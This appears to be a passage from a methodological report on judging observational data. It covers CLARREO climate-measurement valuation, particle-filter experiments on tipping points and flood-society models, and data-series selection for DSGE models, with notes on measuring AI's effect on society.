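Suppose the true cloud trend is 0.4% per decade, and researchers want to be 95% certain that it exceeds −0.1% per decade, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 2 °C. The difference of 0.5% per decade must be at least 1.65 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most 0.30% per decade, or 0.030% per year. Solving the formula for Δt gives 51 years with CERES alone and 19 years with CLARREO. These are typical times, and random variation would make the actual times shorter or longer.

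CLARREO reduces the total variance by a factor of 18 but the waiting time by a factor of only 2.6, the cube root of 18. A perfect instrument would still need 16 years because of natural variability. Even a large improvement on CLARREO's accuracy would therefore save less than four years.

In *Climate change observation accuracy*, Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues (2016) claim that CLARREO would narrow the uncertainty about climate sensitivity 15 to 20 years earlier. The National Academies estimate that halving the uncertainty would take 50 years of data from CERES alone, 23 years with CLARREO and 19 years with a perfect system, which implies a larger gain from CLARREO.

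The gain is smaller if we count the data CERES has already collected. A 50-year record starting in 2000 would end in 2050, and a 23-year record starting with a CLARREO launch in 2020 would have ended in 2043, only 7 years earlier. These figures assume that the instruments last five years. If they last ten years, each calibration error persists for longer, and the formula gives a gain of about 19 years. The claimed gain of 15 to 20 years is therefore reasonable under some assumptions but not others.

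Cooke and colleagues start both records in 2020 and ignore earlier data because, they argue, uncertainty about air pollution made those data a poor guide to climate sensitivity. They may be right, but the omission favors CLARREO, just as leaving out existing observations favors a new weather satellite.

The National Academies also ranked the options with a much simpler score, which multiplies importance, usefulness, quality and the chance of success. CERES with ordinary weather imagers scored 1.0, and adding CLARREO raised the score to 3.3, even though the committee gave CERES credit for its 20-year head start. The imagers on their own scored zero because the committee rated their quality as zero. A committee can calculate such a score without building a climate model, but the ranking then depends directly on numbers its members choose.

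### What an earlier answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the data instead of without them. To calculate it, researchers have to say who will decide what, and when. Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues (2013), in *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems*, assume that the world keeps emitting as usual until scientists are confident that a chosen variable, the trigger variable, has passed a critical value. Their trigger variable is the rate of warming, and the main calculation works like this:

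1. Draw a climate sensitivity at random from a probability distribution.
2. Use an economic model of climate change to work out how fast the world warms at that sensitivity.
3. Use the trend formula to find the year in which the existing satellites would establish, with 95% confidence, that warming exceeds 0.2 °C per decade. Do the same for CLARREO.
4. Switch the world to a lower emissions path in each of those years.
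5. Add up the climate damage that each switch avoids and convert it to present value.
6. Subtract the result for the existing satellites from the result for CLARREO, and average over many draws.

Step 5 requires a discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. Damage of $100 fifty years from now counts as $23 today at a 3% rate and $9 at a 5% rate.

The answer was $11.7 trillion in 2008 dollars at a discount rate of 3%, $17.6 trillion at 2.5% and $3.1 trillion at 5%. Other choices of emissions path, trigger and launch date widened the range to $2–30 trillion.

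Most of the benefit in the model comes from cutting emissions at all. At 3%, expected damage is $209 trillion if the world never switches, $65 trillion if it switches when the existing satellites reach the trigger, and $54 trillion if it switches when CLARREO does. CLARREO accounts for only the last $12 trillion or so of the reduction.

The first study left out the cost of cutting emissions. *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) includes it and finds that better data can then have a negative value. With a 5% discount rate and a commitment to the most drastic emissions path, CLARREO would make the world $1.2 trillion worse off, because it would start the cuts sooner and, at that rate, they cost more than the damage they prevent.

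A decision-maker who can choose a response after seeing the data avoids this problem. Cooke and colleagues therefore let society pick the best of three emissions paths once it reaches the trigger, and call the resulting gain a real option value. The trigger date helps society choose because it narrows the range of possible climate sensitivities. If CLARREO reaches the trigger in 2040, the sensitivity must be between about 3.4 and 4.7 °C, since a higher value would have set it off earlier and a lower one later. The option value of CLARREO is $16.7 trillion, $9.0 trillion or $1.1 trillion at the three discount rates.

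### Would anyone act on the answer?

Cooke and colleagues describe their decision rule as a tool for valuing information, "not a prediction of societal behavior." They offer no evidence that governments would switch when scientists became confident, so it is worth checking how much the result depends on that assumption.

Governments might ignore the data. Wielicki and colleagues estimate that thirty years of a full climate observing system, of which CLARREO would be only a part, would cost an extra $200 billion to $250 billion. If the benefit is $11.7 trillion when governments respond as assumed and zero when they don't, the system's expected benefit would exceed its cost even if that response is unlikely, as long as its probability is above about 2%.

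The estimated gain is more open to doubt about whether the satellite would change when governments act. If governments cut emissions for other reasons before either system reaches the trigger, both systems lead to the same policy, and the only gain left is any help in adjusting the cuts. The gain also disappears if politicians are only using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, because they would find another excuse. The 2% figure doesn't cover these cases, since it rests on the assumption that a government willing to act is waiting for the data.

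The switch is also unrealistically fast. In the scenarios, a switch in 2045 immediately cuts the world's yearly carbon emissions from 16.7 billion tons to 11.2 billion on the mildest of the three paths, and to 4.2 billion on the most drastic. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this sudden drop. A slower transition would avoid less damage under both observing systems, but its effect on the difference between them is harder to predict.

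CLARREO becomes more valuable when society requires more proof before acting, at least for moderate triggers. Raising the required confidence from 95% to 97.5% increases its value from $11.7 trillion to $14.2 trillion, because the change delays the less accurate satellites more than it delays CLARREO. But if society requires too much proof, neither system can provide it in time to do much good. In the study of cloud measurements, raising the trigger from −0.1% to 1% per decade reduces the value from $19.9 trillion to $2.0 trillion.

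To value labor-share data in this way, a statistics office would have to assume a threshold at which a government acts and what the results of acting would be. Ranking indicators by how much they narrow the uncertainty about coupling strengths avoids those assumptions, but it can't show whether even the best indicator is worth its cost.

### Clouds against temperature

The 2013 calculation used temperature because the trigger was easy to define, but temperature is only indirectly related to the cloud feedback that CLARREO would help to pin down. Cooke and colleagues repeated the option-value calculation with the cloud trend as the trigger variable. It came out at roughly twice the value:

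| Discount rate | Better temperature data | Better cloud data |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $16.7 trillion | $38.8 trillion |
| 3% | $9.0 trillion | $19.9 trillion |
| 5% | $1.1 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

Temperature data generally reach their trigger sooner than cloud data. Improving the cloud measurements saves more time, though, because the existing ones are so slow to produce an answer. For climate sensitivities between about 4.0 and 5.9 °C, the improved system would reach the cloud trigger around 2040 and the existing one between 2070 and 2080.

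The cloud calculation assumes that society watches only clouds, but a government that already had temperature data would probably not wait until the 2070s. Some of the $19.9 trillion gain is therefore measured against a situation that is unlikely to arise. A fairer test would include the existing temperature data in both cases.

*Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2020) again concludes that better cloud data would be worth more than better temperature data. According to a note in the paper, the comparison assumed that cloud instruments last ten years and temperature instruments last five. The longer lifetime makes the existing cloud measurements look worse, because their calibration errors take longer to average out. In the worked example above, switching to five-year instruments reduces CLARREO's advantage from 32 years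 to 23. Better cloud data might still be worth more if the lifetimes were equal, but the gap would probably be smaller.

### A demonstration on the space station

The full CLARREO mission has not flown. It would have carried one instrument for reflected sunlight, one for outgoing heat and one for radio occultation. In 2016 NASA funded a cheaper demonstration, the CLARREO Pathfinder, with only the sunlight instrument. NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder Exec Summary 20160422* (2016) schedules the flight for around 2020, followed by one year of operation and one year of analysis.

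SpaceX launched the Pathfinder to the International Space Station on 15 May 2026, and NASA installed it outside the station a week later, according to NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2026). NASA reported that it had recorded its first measurements by July.

NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* (2025) states that higher accuracy makes it possible to detect changes in the Earth system "decades sooner". That can be true only of a long record, since a year of data is far too short to reveal a cloud trend. Wielicki and colleagues expected the Pathfinder's record to be shorter than the five years needed to begin the full mission's climate benchmarks. The Pathfinder is meant to prove that the instrument stays accurate in orbit and that researchers can use it to correct other satellites' measurements.

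The Pathfinder may also be less accurate than the system in the calculations. NASA's *CLARREO Pathfinder* gives a standard error of 0.3% to 0.6% for the instrument's measurements across the spectrum, while Cooke and colleagues assumed a calibration error of 0.15%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because errors at different wavelengths can partly cancel. But if a permanent system had a calibration error of 0.3%, the record in the worked example would need to be 25 years long instead of 19.

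In these models, delay also lowers the value of better cloud data. At a 3% discount rate, it falls from $19.9 trillion for a launch in 2020 to $14.2 trillion in 2030 and $11.3 trillion in 2035. A short demonstration in 2026 doesn't stop that decline unless a permanent system follows it.

### Simulating climate observations

The dollar calculations use a formula for the errors and don't generate synthetic observations. But Wielicki and colleagues report that groups at several universities and a US climate laboratory ran climate OSSEs for other parts of CLARREO's design, to decide which wavelengths the instruments should cover and how finely to separate those wavelengths. One set of studies found that outgoing heat responds nearly linearly to climate change even when clouds are present, so the mission didn't need to find cloud-free views of the whole Earth.

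Climate OSSEs are harder to check than weather OSSEs because a forecast for the next century can't be tested within days, as a weather forecast can. *Climate Observing System Simulation Experiments* (2016) warns that the results of some climate OSSEs depend heavily on the climate model, especially when researchers use a global model to find which measurements are sensitive to a particular parameter. It recommends using methods that don't depend on a model wherever possible. The trend formula comes close because it needs only estimates of the errors and the natural variability, but researchers still need a model to infer climate sensitivity from a cloud trend.

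### Predicting a tipping point from calm data

A trend formula is little help if the system can change abruptly. Kubo and Sawada (2024), in *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability*, ran an OSSE to test whether observations made before a collapse could help predict it. They used two simple models, one of the Amazon rainforest and one of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents.

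In the forest model, *v* is the rainforest's share of the vegetation and *T* is the temperature in fully forested areas:

d*v*/d*t* = *g* *v*(1 − *v*) − 0.2*v*

*g* = 2 × [1 − ((*T* + 5(1 − *v*) − 28) / 10)²]

The growth rate, *g*, falls as the local temperature rises above 28 °C. Losing forest raises the local temperature, which slows growth and leads to further loss. At 32.9 °C these equations give a stable forest share of about 85%. At 34.7 °C the share is about 65%, and with slightly more warming no stable forest remains.

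Kubo and Sawada took synthetic observations of either the forest share or the strength of the ocean circulation from the years before the truth run crossed its threshold. The estimating model had the same equations, but two of its parameters were unknown. They estimated these with a particle filter, a data assimilation method that runs many copies of the model at once. They started 1,000 copies with random values for the two parameters. After each new observation, the filter replaced copies that had predicted it poorly with slightly altered versions of those that had predicted it well. The score was the share of copies that correctly predicted the collapse, averaged over 100 trials.

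Without data, the copies disagreed widely about whether the forest would collapse. In one example, observations with 20% errors hardly helped, while those with 2.5% errors produced an accurate prediction and nearly correct parameters. Frequency mattered much less than accuracy, and one observation every 20 years was often enough. Accuracy might also matter more for an office choosing between a frequent, rough survey and a rare, careful one, although a fast-changing society could need more frequent data than a forest.

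The results also depended on internal variability, the system's natural fluctuations. In the forest model, observations with 5% errors didn't improve the prediction when the temperature varied little, but they improved it greatly when it varied a lot. A system that stays near its stable state reveals little about the parameters that would make it unstable. Predictions were good only when the variability was larger than the observation error. Early warning required more accurate data for a similar reason. When Kubo and Sawada ended the observations up to 62 years before the threshold, the system was still calm.

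Natural variability has the opposite effect in the CLARREO formula, where it delays detection of a steady trend because everything other than the trend is treated as noise. Kubo and Sawada's method includes a model of how the system responds to disturbances, so each disturbance serves as a small experiment. Similarly, a recession or a sudden wave of automation might reveal more about the coupling strengths in a society than data from a calm decade, if the model represents the response correctly.

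Kubo and Sawada apply their threshold to existing measurements. For satellite measurements of the Amazon's greenness, they divide variability of 0.03 by an error of 0.01 and get a ratio of 3, which is above 1. For instruments moored in the Atlantic, the variability is 0.9 million cubic meters per second and the error is 1.5 million, a ratio of 0.6. They conclude that the Atlantic data aren't accurate enough to predict a collapse. The Atlantic figures are odd, however, because the recorded variability includes the measurement error and so shouldn't be smaller than it unless the two refer to different averaging periods.

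The threshold of 1 is probably too optimistic for real systems, because the estimating model had the right equations, the right starting state and unbiased observations. This makes the test close to an identical twin experiment. Kubo and Sawada call their models oversimplified and want to repeat the test with realistic models of the Earth system.

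## Testing observations of a society that lives with floods

Kubo and Sawada's models of the Amazon and the Atlantic contain no people. Four years earlier, Sawada tried the same approach on a model in which a community and a river affect each other. That study appears to be the closest published precedent for testing indicators of AI's effect on society. Its variables include the community's memory of past floods, which is about as hard to measure as trust or human influence.

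### A town, a river and a levee

Sawada and Hanazaki (2020), in *Socio-hydrological data assimilation*, used a flood model that Giuliano Di Baldassarre and colleagues published in 2013. The model moves in steps of one year and tracks four quantities:

- *G*, the size of the settlement, which also stands for its wealth
- *D*, the distance from the river to the middle of the settlement
- *H*, the height of the levees
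- *M*, the community's memory of floods, or its awareness of the risk

In a year without a flood, they change like this:

d*G*/d*t* = 0.02 × (1 − *D*/5,000) × *G*

d*D*/d*t* = (*M* − *D*/12,000) × *b*/√*G*

d*H*/d*t* = −*q* × *H*

d*M*/d*t* = −*m* × *M*

The settlement grows by up to 2% a year, and more slowly the farther it is from the river. People move away from the river while they remember floods well and move back as they forget. How fast they move depends on *b*, the rate at which they can build new properties. Levees decay at rate *q*, and memory fades at rate *m*.

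A flood happens when high water tops the levee. In the model's units, water at a height of 4 destroys about 33% of a settlement 1,000 from the river, but just under 10% of one 4,000 away. Memory then jumps by the fraction destroyed. If the damage exceeds the cost of higher levees and the community can still afford them, it raises the levees by 1.1 times the overflow, and memory rises only half as much.

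These rules produce what researchers call the levee effect, in which high levees give people a false sense of security. With *m* = 0.05, memory halves every 14 years. If a flood leaves memory at 0.4, people prefer to live 4,800 from the river, where the settlement barely grows. If new levees then keep the town dry for 30 years, memory falls to 0.09 and the preferred distance to about 1,070. The town then grows by about 1.6% a year, but the next flood to top the levees will destroy much more of it.

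### How the filter works

Sawada and Hanazaki estimated the state and the parameters with a particle filter, the method that Kubo and Sawada later used for the rainforest. After each observation, the filter updates its copies of the model in three steps:

1. Give each copy a weight according to how well it predicted the observation. With bell-shaped errors, a copy that misses by one standard error gets 61% of the weight of a perfect match. A miss of two standard errors gets 14%, and a miss of three gets 1%.
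2. Draw a new set of copies at random, in proportion to the weights, so that a copy that fits well can appear several times.
3. Alter each copy's parameters slightly so that the duplicates don't stay identical. The alterations are larger when a few copies hold most of the weight.

The filter keeps or discards whole copies, including the variables nobody observed. If only copies with strong flood memory predict the population correctly, it will keep only those copies. The filter can therefore estimate memory from population data, if the model links the two correctly.

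### Three synthetic experiments

In each experiment, Sawada and Hanazaki took synthetic observations of all four quantities and of flood severity every 10 years, with a standard error of 10% of the true value. They ran 5,000 copies. Each copy had random errors of about 15% in its record of high water, because real records are inexact.

The estimating model had the right parameters in the first experiment. In the second, four were unknown: the building rate, the levee decay rate, the memory loss rate and the cost of raising levees. In the third, two of the four also changed over the 500 years of the truth run, with the building rate rising from 5,000 to 40,000 and the memory loss rate from 0.01 to 0.10, while the estimating model treated both as constants.

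The table shows how much of the error the observations removed, calculated from the revised manuscript that accompanies *Response letter of hess-2020-19-Report #2*.

| Quantity | Parameters known | Four unknown | Four unknown, two drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement size | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| Distance from river | 89% | 95% | 91% |
| Levee height | 47% | 83% | 82% |
| Memory of floods | 23% | 60% | 58% |
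| Cost of raising levees | – | 79% | 75% |
| Building rate | – | 78% | 61% |
| Levee decay rate | – | 43% | 38% |
| Memory loss rate | – | 84% | 81% |

The estimate of memory improved least of the four state variables, even though the filter received a fairly accurate reading of it every 10 years. This is probably because memory jumps with each flood and then fades, so a reading taken once a decade soon goes out of date.

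The percentages for the parameters make the estimates look more accurate than they were. The memory loss rate still had a typical error of 0.024 around a true value of 0.05. Within that range, a community's memory of a flood could take from 9 to 27 years to fade by half. This error is an average over the whole run, including the early years when the filter had few data, so the final estimates were probably closer to the true values.

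The estimates still improved when observations came only once in 50 or 100 years, or had errors of 25%. The filter needed few copies when the parameters were known (20 did about as well as 5,000), but more when it had to estimate the parameters.

The third experiment comes closest to testing a flawed model. The filter followed both drifting parameters, but only after Sawada and Hanazaki increased the random changes to the building rate. They could tell that the original setting was too small because they knew the true path, which nobody would know with real data.

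### One kind of data at a time

Sawada and Hanazaki also gave the filter each kind of observation alone. Observing settlement size improved the estimates of all four state variables. Observing flood severity helped little, since most of the time there was no flood to observe. Observing levee height barely improved the estimates of distance or memory. Observing only flood severity, distance or memory made the estimate of levee height worse than with no observations.

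In *Interactive comment on “Socio-hydrologic data assimilation”* (2020), an anonymous referee called these results counterintuitive, because floods and awareness lead communities to build levees. Sawada and Hanazaki replied in *Response letter of hess-2020-19-RC1* that floods and awareness affect whether a community raises its levees, but the water level determines by how much. The filter's estimate of the water level was rough, and observing memory didn't improve it.

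This explains why the data didn't help, but not why they made the estimates worse. In an exact calculation, correct data can't make an estimate worse on average, so the cause was probably either the filter's approximations or chance, since each experiment used only one truth run. An office that got such a result for a social indicator should repeat the test with more truth runs before rejecting the indicator.

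The most useful observations for estimating a parameter were usually those of the variable it directly affects. For example, observing distance greatly improved the estimate of the building rate.

These comparisons all use a baseline with no social data. An office that already has population figures needs to know what levee heights would add, and the synthetic experiments didn't test that.

### Rome

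The first version of the study contained only synthetic data. One referee asked what its purpose was "if not just a mere numerical exercise", and a second also suggested a realistic case. Sawada and Hanazaki then added a test on Rome, using river levels, levee heights and population figures read off a published graph. They assumed errors of 10% for levee height and 25% for population.

Without the levee and population data, the copies split into two groups. In one, Rome built high levees and grew steadily. In the other, it had no levees, and floods repeatedly damaged its economy. The real city built levees after a severe flood in December 1870 and has had no major flood losses since. When the filter received both the levee and population data, it converged on the first path.

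Population alone gave nearly the same result. The filter reproduced the high levees without any levee measurements, which makes this a fair test on withheld data. The result also suggests that levee heights add little once population is known. Levee heights alone left distance, population and memory much more uncertain. Population was probably so informative because, in the model, a city that floods repeatedly can't grow steadily, so the growth figures ruled out most of the copies without levees.

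The parameters remained very uncertain because there were few observations. The test also couldn't check the estimates of memory, since nobody had measured how well Romans remembered the flood. Choosing between two very different histories of one city is much easier than measuring how strongly one part of a society affects another.

### American counties

In meteorology, a reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather from a model and old observations. Langhu and Sawada (2025), in *Towards reanalysis of human-flood interactions*, built a prototype reanalysis of floods and people in US counties. They assimilated levee heights and population into a flood model, which narrowed the range of possible histories, but collective memory and other unobserved variables stayed uncertain.

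They also report that many communities have become more vulnerable as their flood protection has improved, because people are less prepared. The reanalysis is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. Flood models of this kind assume that people's memory of floods fades when levees prevent them. Without data on memory, a reconstruction from such a model will show memory declining in well-protected places whether or not it did.

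A model of AI and society could mislead in the same way. If its equations reduce people's political influence when their share of income falls, and the only data are on income, the reconstructed history will show a loss of influence whenever that share falls. Researchers would need some direct evidence on influence to tell whether that loss occurred or was only assumed in the model.

*Forecasting human-water interactions* proposes using the same method to monitor and predict "unprecedented social phenomena". The county results suggest that this will be difficult for anything that depends heavily on memory.

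### What else the referees questioned

The first referee asked whether the good results came from assuming small observation errors. Sawada and Hanazaki answered that 10% is already larger than is usual in meteorology, and added the tests with errors of up to 25%. The referee also worried that the choice of unknown parameters had biased the results. Sawada and Hanazaki replied that they had taken one from each of the equations for the economy, politics, technology and society, and that the parameters of the flood equation depend mostly on the shape of the land. That is reasonable for flooding, but in a model of AI and society, no equation would have parameters based on something that can be measured as reliably as land.

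The second referee wanted more of the parameters to change over time, as they do in reality. The original study had varied only the memory loss rate. Sawada and Hanazaki added the building rate but kept the other two parameters fixed, because changes in those had too little effect on the state variables for the method to track them. They also argued that if every parameter can vary, the model no longer constrains the results, and there is little point in using it.

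In the second round of peer review, the first referee asked how anyone would observe flood awareness and decide how large the observation error was. Sawada and Hanazaki agreed that this was a major limitation. Earlier studies had used interviews and counts of Google searches as proxies. In their synthetic experiments, Sawada and Hanazaki instead took awareness from the truth run and added noise. The experiments therefore leave out representativeness error, which could be the largest error in a real survey of awareness.

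The referee also asked how awareness could be greater than 1, and Sawada and Hanazaki replied that nothing in the equations prevents it, because *M* isn't a ratio or a normalized variable. But an observation operator has to convert *M* into survey answers or search counts, and that is hard to do for quantities with no natural scale, such as *M* and "human influence."

In the first round of review of *Socio-hydrological data assimilation* (2020), neither referee asked for a truth run from a different model, although Hoffman and Atlas would expect one in a weather OSSE. The review record lists Di Baldassarre, the lead author of the flood model, as the editor. This overlap may be hard to avoid in a young field, but it isn't ideal when the model needs scrutiny.

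### From floods to AI

The flood experiments show that a hidden social variable can be estimated from other data when the equations are known. When they aren't, the variable's effect can be hard to distinguish from that of a coupling strength. Suppose a settlement has a size of 1 million and lies 3,000 from the river. It moves away from the river by 2.5 a year if memory is 0.5 and the building rate is 10,000, but also if memory is 0.375 and the building rate is 20,000. A researcher who sees only the movement can't tell whether people remember floods well and build slowly, or remember them less well and build quickly.

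In the flood model, later data can separate the two cases because the equations fix how much each flood adds to memory. No such rule exists for public trust in AI. If people start to rely more on AI for information, they may trust it more, or the same level of trust may have a larger effect on what they do. Even rough surveys of trust would help separate these explanations.

The success with one observation per century is less encouraging than it sounds, because the truth run continued past year 750. Even that schedule gave the filter at least seven rounds of data, spread over many floods and long periods of forgetting. Ten yearly reports on AI would provide as many rounds but might cover only one major shock. Rome is the more relevant case, and its data identified the right history but left the parameters uncertain. An office that wants to know coupling strengths should expect the same difficulty,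 although economists at least have long, regular series.

Levee height was a poor indicator because it depended heavily on the water level, an outside influence for which the filter had only approximate values. Lobbying data could have the same weakness. If spending mostly follows the legislative calendar, it will be of little use for estimating how economic power turns into political power unless the model includes the calendar.

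The drifting parameters may matter most for AI, because the technology could change the strength of the links. For example, a company that can automate its lobbying might get more influence from each dollar than before. A model with fixed strengths would miss this, but one in which every strength can change would fit almost any data and predict very little. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which links may change, and they should repeat the ranking with different choices.

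## Choosing data series for macroeconomic models

Economists have far more data than Sawada and Hanazaki had for Rome, including decades of quarterly figures on output, wages and prices. They still struggle to estimate many of the parameters in their models, and their estimates depend partly on which series they use.

Most research on which data series to use concerns dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. A DSGE model describes an economy in which households and firms plan ahead, make the best choices they can, and trade in markets that balance supply and demand. Random shocks, such as a jump in productivity or an unexpected rise in interest rates, cause its booms and recessions.

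### Why a model can't use every series

DSGE models usually have more variables than shocks, which makes some variables exact functions of others. *Choosing the variables to estimate singular DSGE models* (Canova, Ferroni and Matthes, 2013) gives an example with two shocks and three variables: inflation, the interest rate and the gap between actual and normal output. In this model, inflation is always a fixed multiple of the output gap.

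Real data never follow such a rule exactly. If the ratio of inflation to the output gap differs between even two quarters, the model cannot produce the data under any parameter values. The usual estimation methods fail because they look for parameter values that make the data probable. Economists call such a model singular.

One remedy is to add shocks until there are as many shocks as series, but some of the added shocks have no clear economic meaning. Another is to assume that some series contain measurement errors. Canova and colleagues instead drop series until the numbers match, so they have to choose which ones to keep.

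### Parameters that more data can't separate

The best series to keep would be those that reveal the most about the parameters. Some parameters stay hidden however long a series runs, like the two link strengths in the toy model when researchers observe only the economy. Suppose *x* affects an intermediate variable with strength *a*, and the intermediate variable affects *y* with strength *b*. If researchers observe only *x* and *y*, the relationship they see is:

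*y* = *a* × *b* × *x* + noise

If the true product is 0.2, the standard error of the estimated product might be 0.1 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 10,000. But 0.25 × 0.8 and 0.4 × 0.5 both equal 0.2, and both pairs fit the data equally well. If a researcher initially believes that each strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the standard deviation for *a* is 0.29. Unlimited data on *x* and *y* reduce it only to 0.23, by ruling out values of *a* below 0.2. Data on the intermediate variable would separate the two strengths.

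Economists often discuss this problem together with weak identification, which is a different problem. In *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models*, Di Molfetta (2016) classifies the product case as partial identification and uses weak identification for cases where the data can separate the parameters, but only barely. Iskrev (2010), in *Parameter Identification in Dynamic Economic Models*, illustrates weak identification with a series in which each value equals 0.7 times the previous value, plus a new shock, minus 0.8 times the previous shock. The two effects nearly cancel, so the series looks almost like pure noise. With 100 observations, his formula gives a standard error of 0.31 for the 0.7 coefficient. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,950 observations, or almost 1,000 years of quarterly data.

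Whether partial identification matters depends on the question. In the version of the toy model with only the economy and politics, each loss heals at a rate of 0.2 per year, so a shock grows if the product of the two link strengths exceeds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An office that wants to know only whether the loop amplifies shocks can therefore estimate just the product. To predict the effect of a policy, it needs to estimate each strength separately, because weakening a link by 0.05 halves the product if that link's strength is 0.1 but reduces it by only an eighth if the strength is 0.4.

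### Four series out of seven

Canova and colleagues tested their approach on a widely used DSGE model that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. The seven candidate series were output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. They kept four shocks (to technology, investment, government spending and monetary policy), so they could use four series at a time. This gave 35 possible sets.

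They judged the sets by two criteria:

- **Identification.** They counted how many independent changes in the parameters would alter the behavior of the chosen series. A set needed a score of 189 to identify every parameter. To detect weak identification, they also checked how sharply the probability of the data fell when a parameter moved away from its assumed value, and compared this with the full model.
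- **Information.** They added the same random noise to the full model and to each four-series version, because the singular model has no usable probability distribution without it. They then chose the set that lost the least information.

No set reached 189. Output, consumption, investment and wages came closest with 186, while consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate came last with 183. On the information criterion, output, consumption, investment and hours came first, followed by the same set with wages in place of hours. Replacing hours with inflation or the interest rate roughly halved the score. The ranking differed slightly in the check for weak identification, where consumption, investment, hours and the interest rate came first and output, consumption, investment and wages came second.

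Canova and colleagues recommend output, consumption and investment, plus either wages or hours. They argue that these series show how households choose between spending now and later, and between work and leisure. Inflation and the interest rate provide overlapping information because the model's central bank sets the rate largely in response to inflation.

Canova and colleagues couldn't determine some parameters from the data, whichever series they chose. One is the share of firms that can't reset their prices in a given quarter. Another determines how quickly a firm loses customers when it charges more than its competitors. Both affect inflation through a single number in the model's equations. With the values they use, 65% of firms can't reset their prices, so a price lasts 2.9 quarters on average. The model behaves the same if the second parameter is zero and the share is 85%, although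 prices then last 6.7 quarters.

### The opposite ranking from the same model

In *Choosing the variables to estimate singular DSGE models*, a comment on the original paper, Iskrev and Ritto (2016) used the information matrix (explained in a later section) to calculate how precisely the parameters could be estimated from each set. After they fixed two parameters that no set can separate from others, all 35 sets identified the rest, so the number of identified parameters didn't help in choosing between sets. On Iskrev and Ritto's overall measure of precision, the best set was the one Canova and colleagues had ranked last for identification, and the worst was the one they had ranked first for information.

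Iskrev and Ritto checked the result by using the model to generate 400 artificial data sets of 150 quarters each and estimating the parameters from them. The errors in the table are averages across parameters. The six key parameters are ones economists often debate, such as the central bank's response to inflation.

| Series used | Identification score | Error, 24 parameters | Error, six key parameters |
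|---|---|---|---|
| Output, consumption, investment, wages | 186 | 0.137 | 0.212 |
| Output, consumption, investment, hours | 185 | 0.176 | 0.392 |
| Consumption, investment, inflation, interest rate | 183 | 0.085 | 0.132 |

Canova and colleagues had run a similar test with the opposite result. They estimated 23 parameters from 150 simulated quarters and checked whether each 90% range contained the true value. Four ranges missed the true value with each of their two recommended sets of series, and nine missed it with the lowest-ranked set. They report that a smaller exercise with 50 samples led to the same conclusions.

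However, counting misses can penalize a precise estimate. The true value of one parameter, the strength of consumers' habits, was 0.71. The lowest-ranked set gave a range of 0.716 to 0.743, which counts as a miss. The set with wages succeeded with a range of 0.593 to 0.720, even though its midpoint is further from the true value.

More seriously, the lowest-ranked set underestimated how long changes in government spending last, giving a range of 0.60 to 0.86 for their persistence when the true value was 0.97. This didn't recur in Iskrev and Ritto's simulations, where the average estimate from the same series was 0.968. The two tests used different estimation methods, which may explain the difference.

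Iskrev and Ritto have the stronger evidence on precision because they used more samples and measured the size of the errors. However, their comment is a working paper, while Canova and colleagues published their paper in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2014.

The best set of series also depends on the parameter values that researchers assume. Canova and colleagues say these values affect the ranking only in rare borderline cases. When Iskrev and Ritto replaced the estimated values with Smets and Wouters's initial guesses, the best set became consumption, hours and the interest rate with either wages or investment, depending on the measure. They suggest averaging the scores over all plausible parameter values. An office ranking social indicators should do the same, since it would know even less about the true values.

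### How much one series adds

Iskrev and Ritto also used the original model, with all seven of its shocks, to measure how much each series reduces uncertainty about each parameter when the other six series are already available. The table shows the percentage reduction for four of the parameters.

| Parameter | Output | Consumption | Investment | Wages | Hours | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
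| Central bank's response to inflation | 3 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 15 | 54 | 45 |
| Share of firms that can't reset prices | 30 | 9 | 21 | 58 | 65 | 36 | 9 |
| Link between wages and past inflation | 2 | 3 | 3 | 84 | 2 | 55 | 5 |
| Strength of consumers' habits | 13 | 39 | 29 | 8 | 25 | 10 | 45 |

Surprisingly, hours and wages are more informative than inflation about how often firms can reset their prices. An office that matched each indicator to the parameter it seems to describe would have wrongly chosen inflation for this one.

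A series can do little to improve the estimate of a parameter, either because the parameter barely affects the data or because other parameters can produce nearly the same effect. Iskrev shows that in a simple growth model, no single series can separate people's patience from the rate at which capital wears out, though any two of the model's four series can. But a second series helps little if it moves almost exactly like the first, as consumption and output do in another of his examples.

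*On the sources of information about latent variables in DSGE models*, a later paper by Iskrev, examines whether asset prices reveal what people expect to happen to the economy. It uses a model by Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe in which people learn about some shocks a year or two in advance. The total value of firms removes 0.8% of the uncertainty about advance news on the productivity of investment when observed alone, but 17.8% when added to seven other series. The interest rate shows the opposite pattern for news about wages, removing 42.3% alone but only 3.5% when added to the same seven series.

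Testing an indicator without the existing data can therefore underrate it as well as overrate it. As in the product example, a measure of political influence might provide little information alone but a lot when combined with income data.

Output adds almost no information in the same model because it is the sum of consumption, investment and government spending. Labor share, which many statistics offices publish, equals wages times hours divided by output, so it would add no information to a model that already had exact figures for all three.

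### Models made of many agents

An agent-based model simulates many separate households, firms or banks that follow rules of behavior. It can represent crises and inequality more easily than a standard DSGE model, but Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) note in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* that agent-based models often have no solution that can be written as a formula. To see how a parameter affects unemployment, researchers have to change it and run the model again, usually many times because each run includes random events.

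Researchers often compare these models with reality using summary statistics, such as average unemployment or the number of bankruptcies. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona say that the choice of statistics strongly influences which parameters researchers can identify. An office using such a model would therefore have to choose both which series to collect and which features of them to match. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona also cite a comparison across 41 models in which no estimation method clearly outperformed the others.

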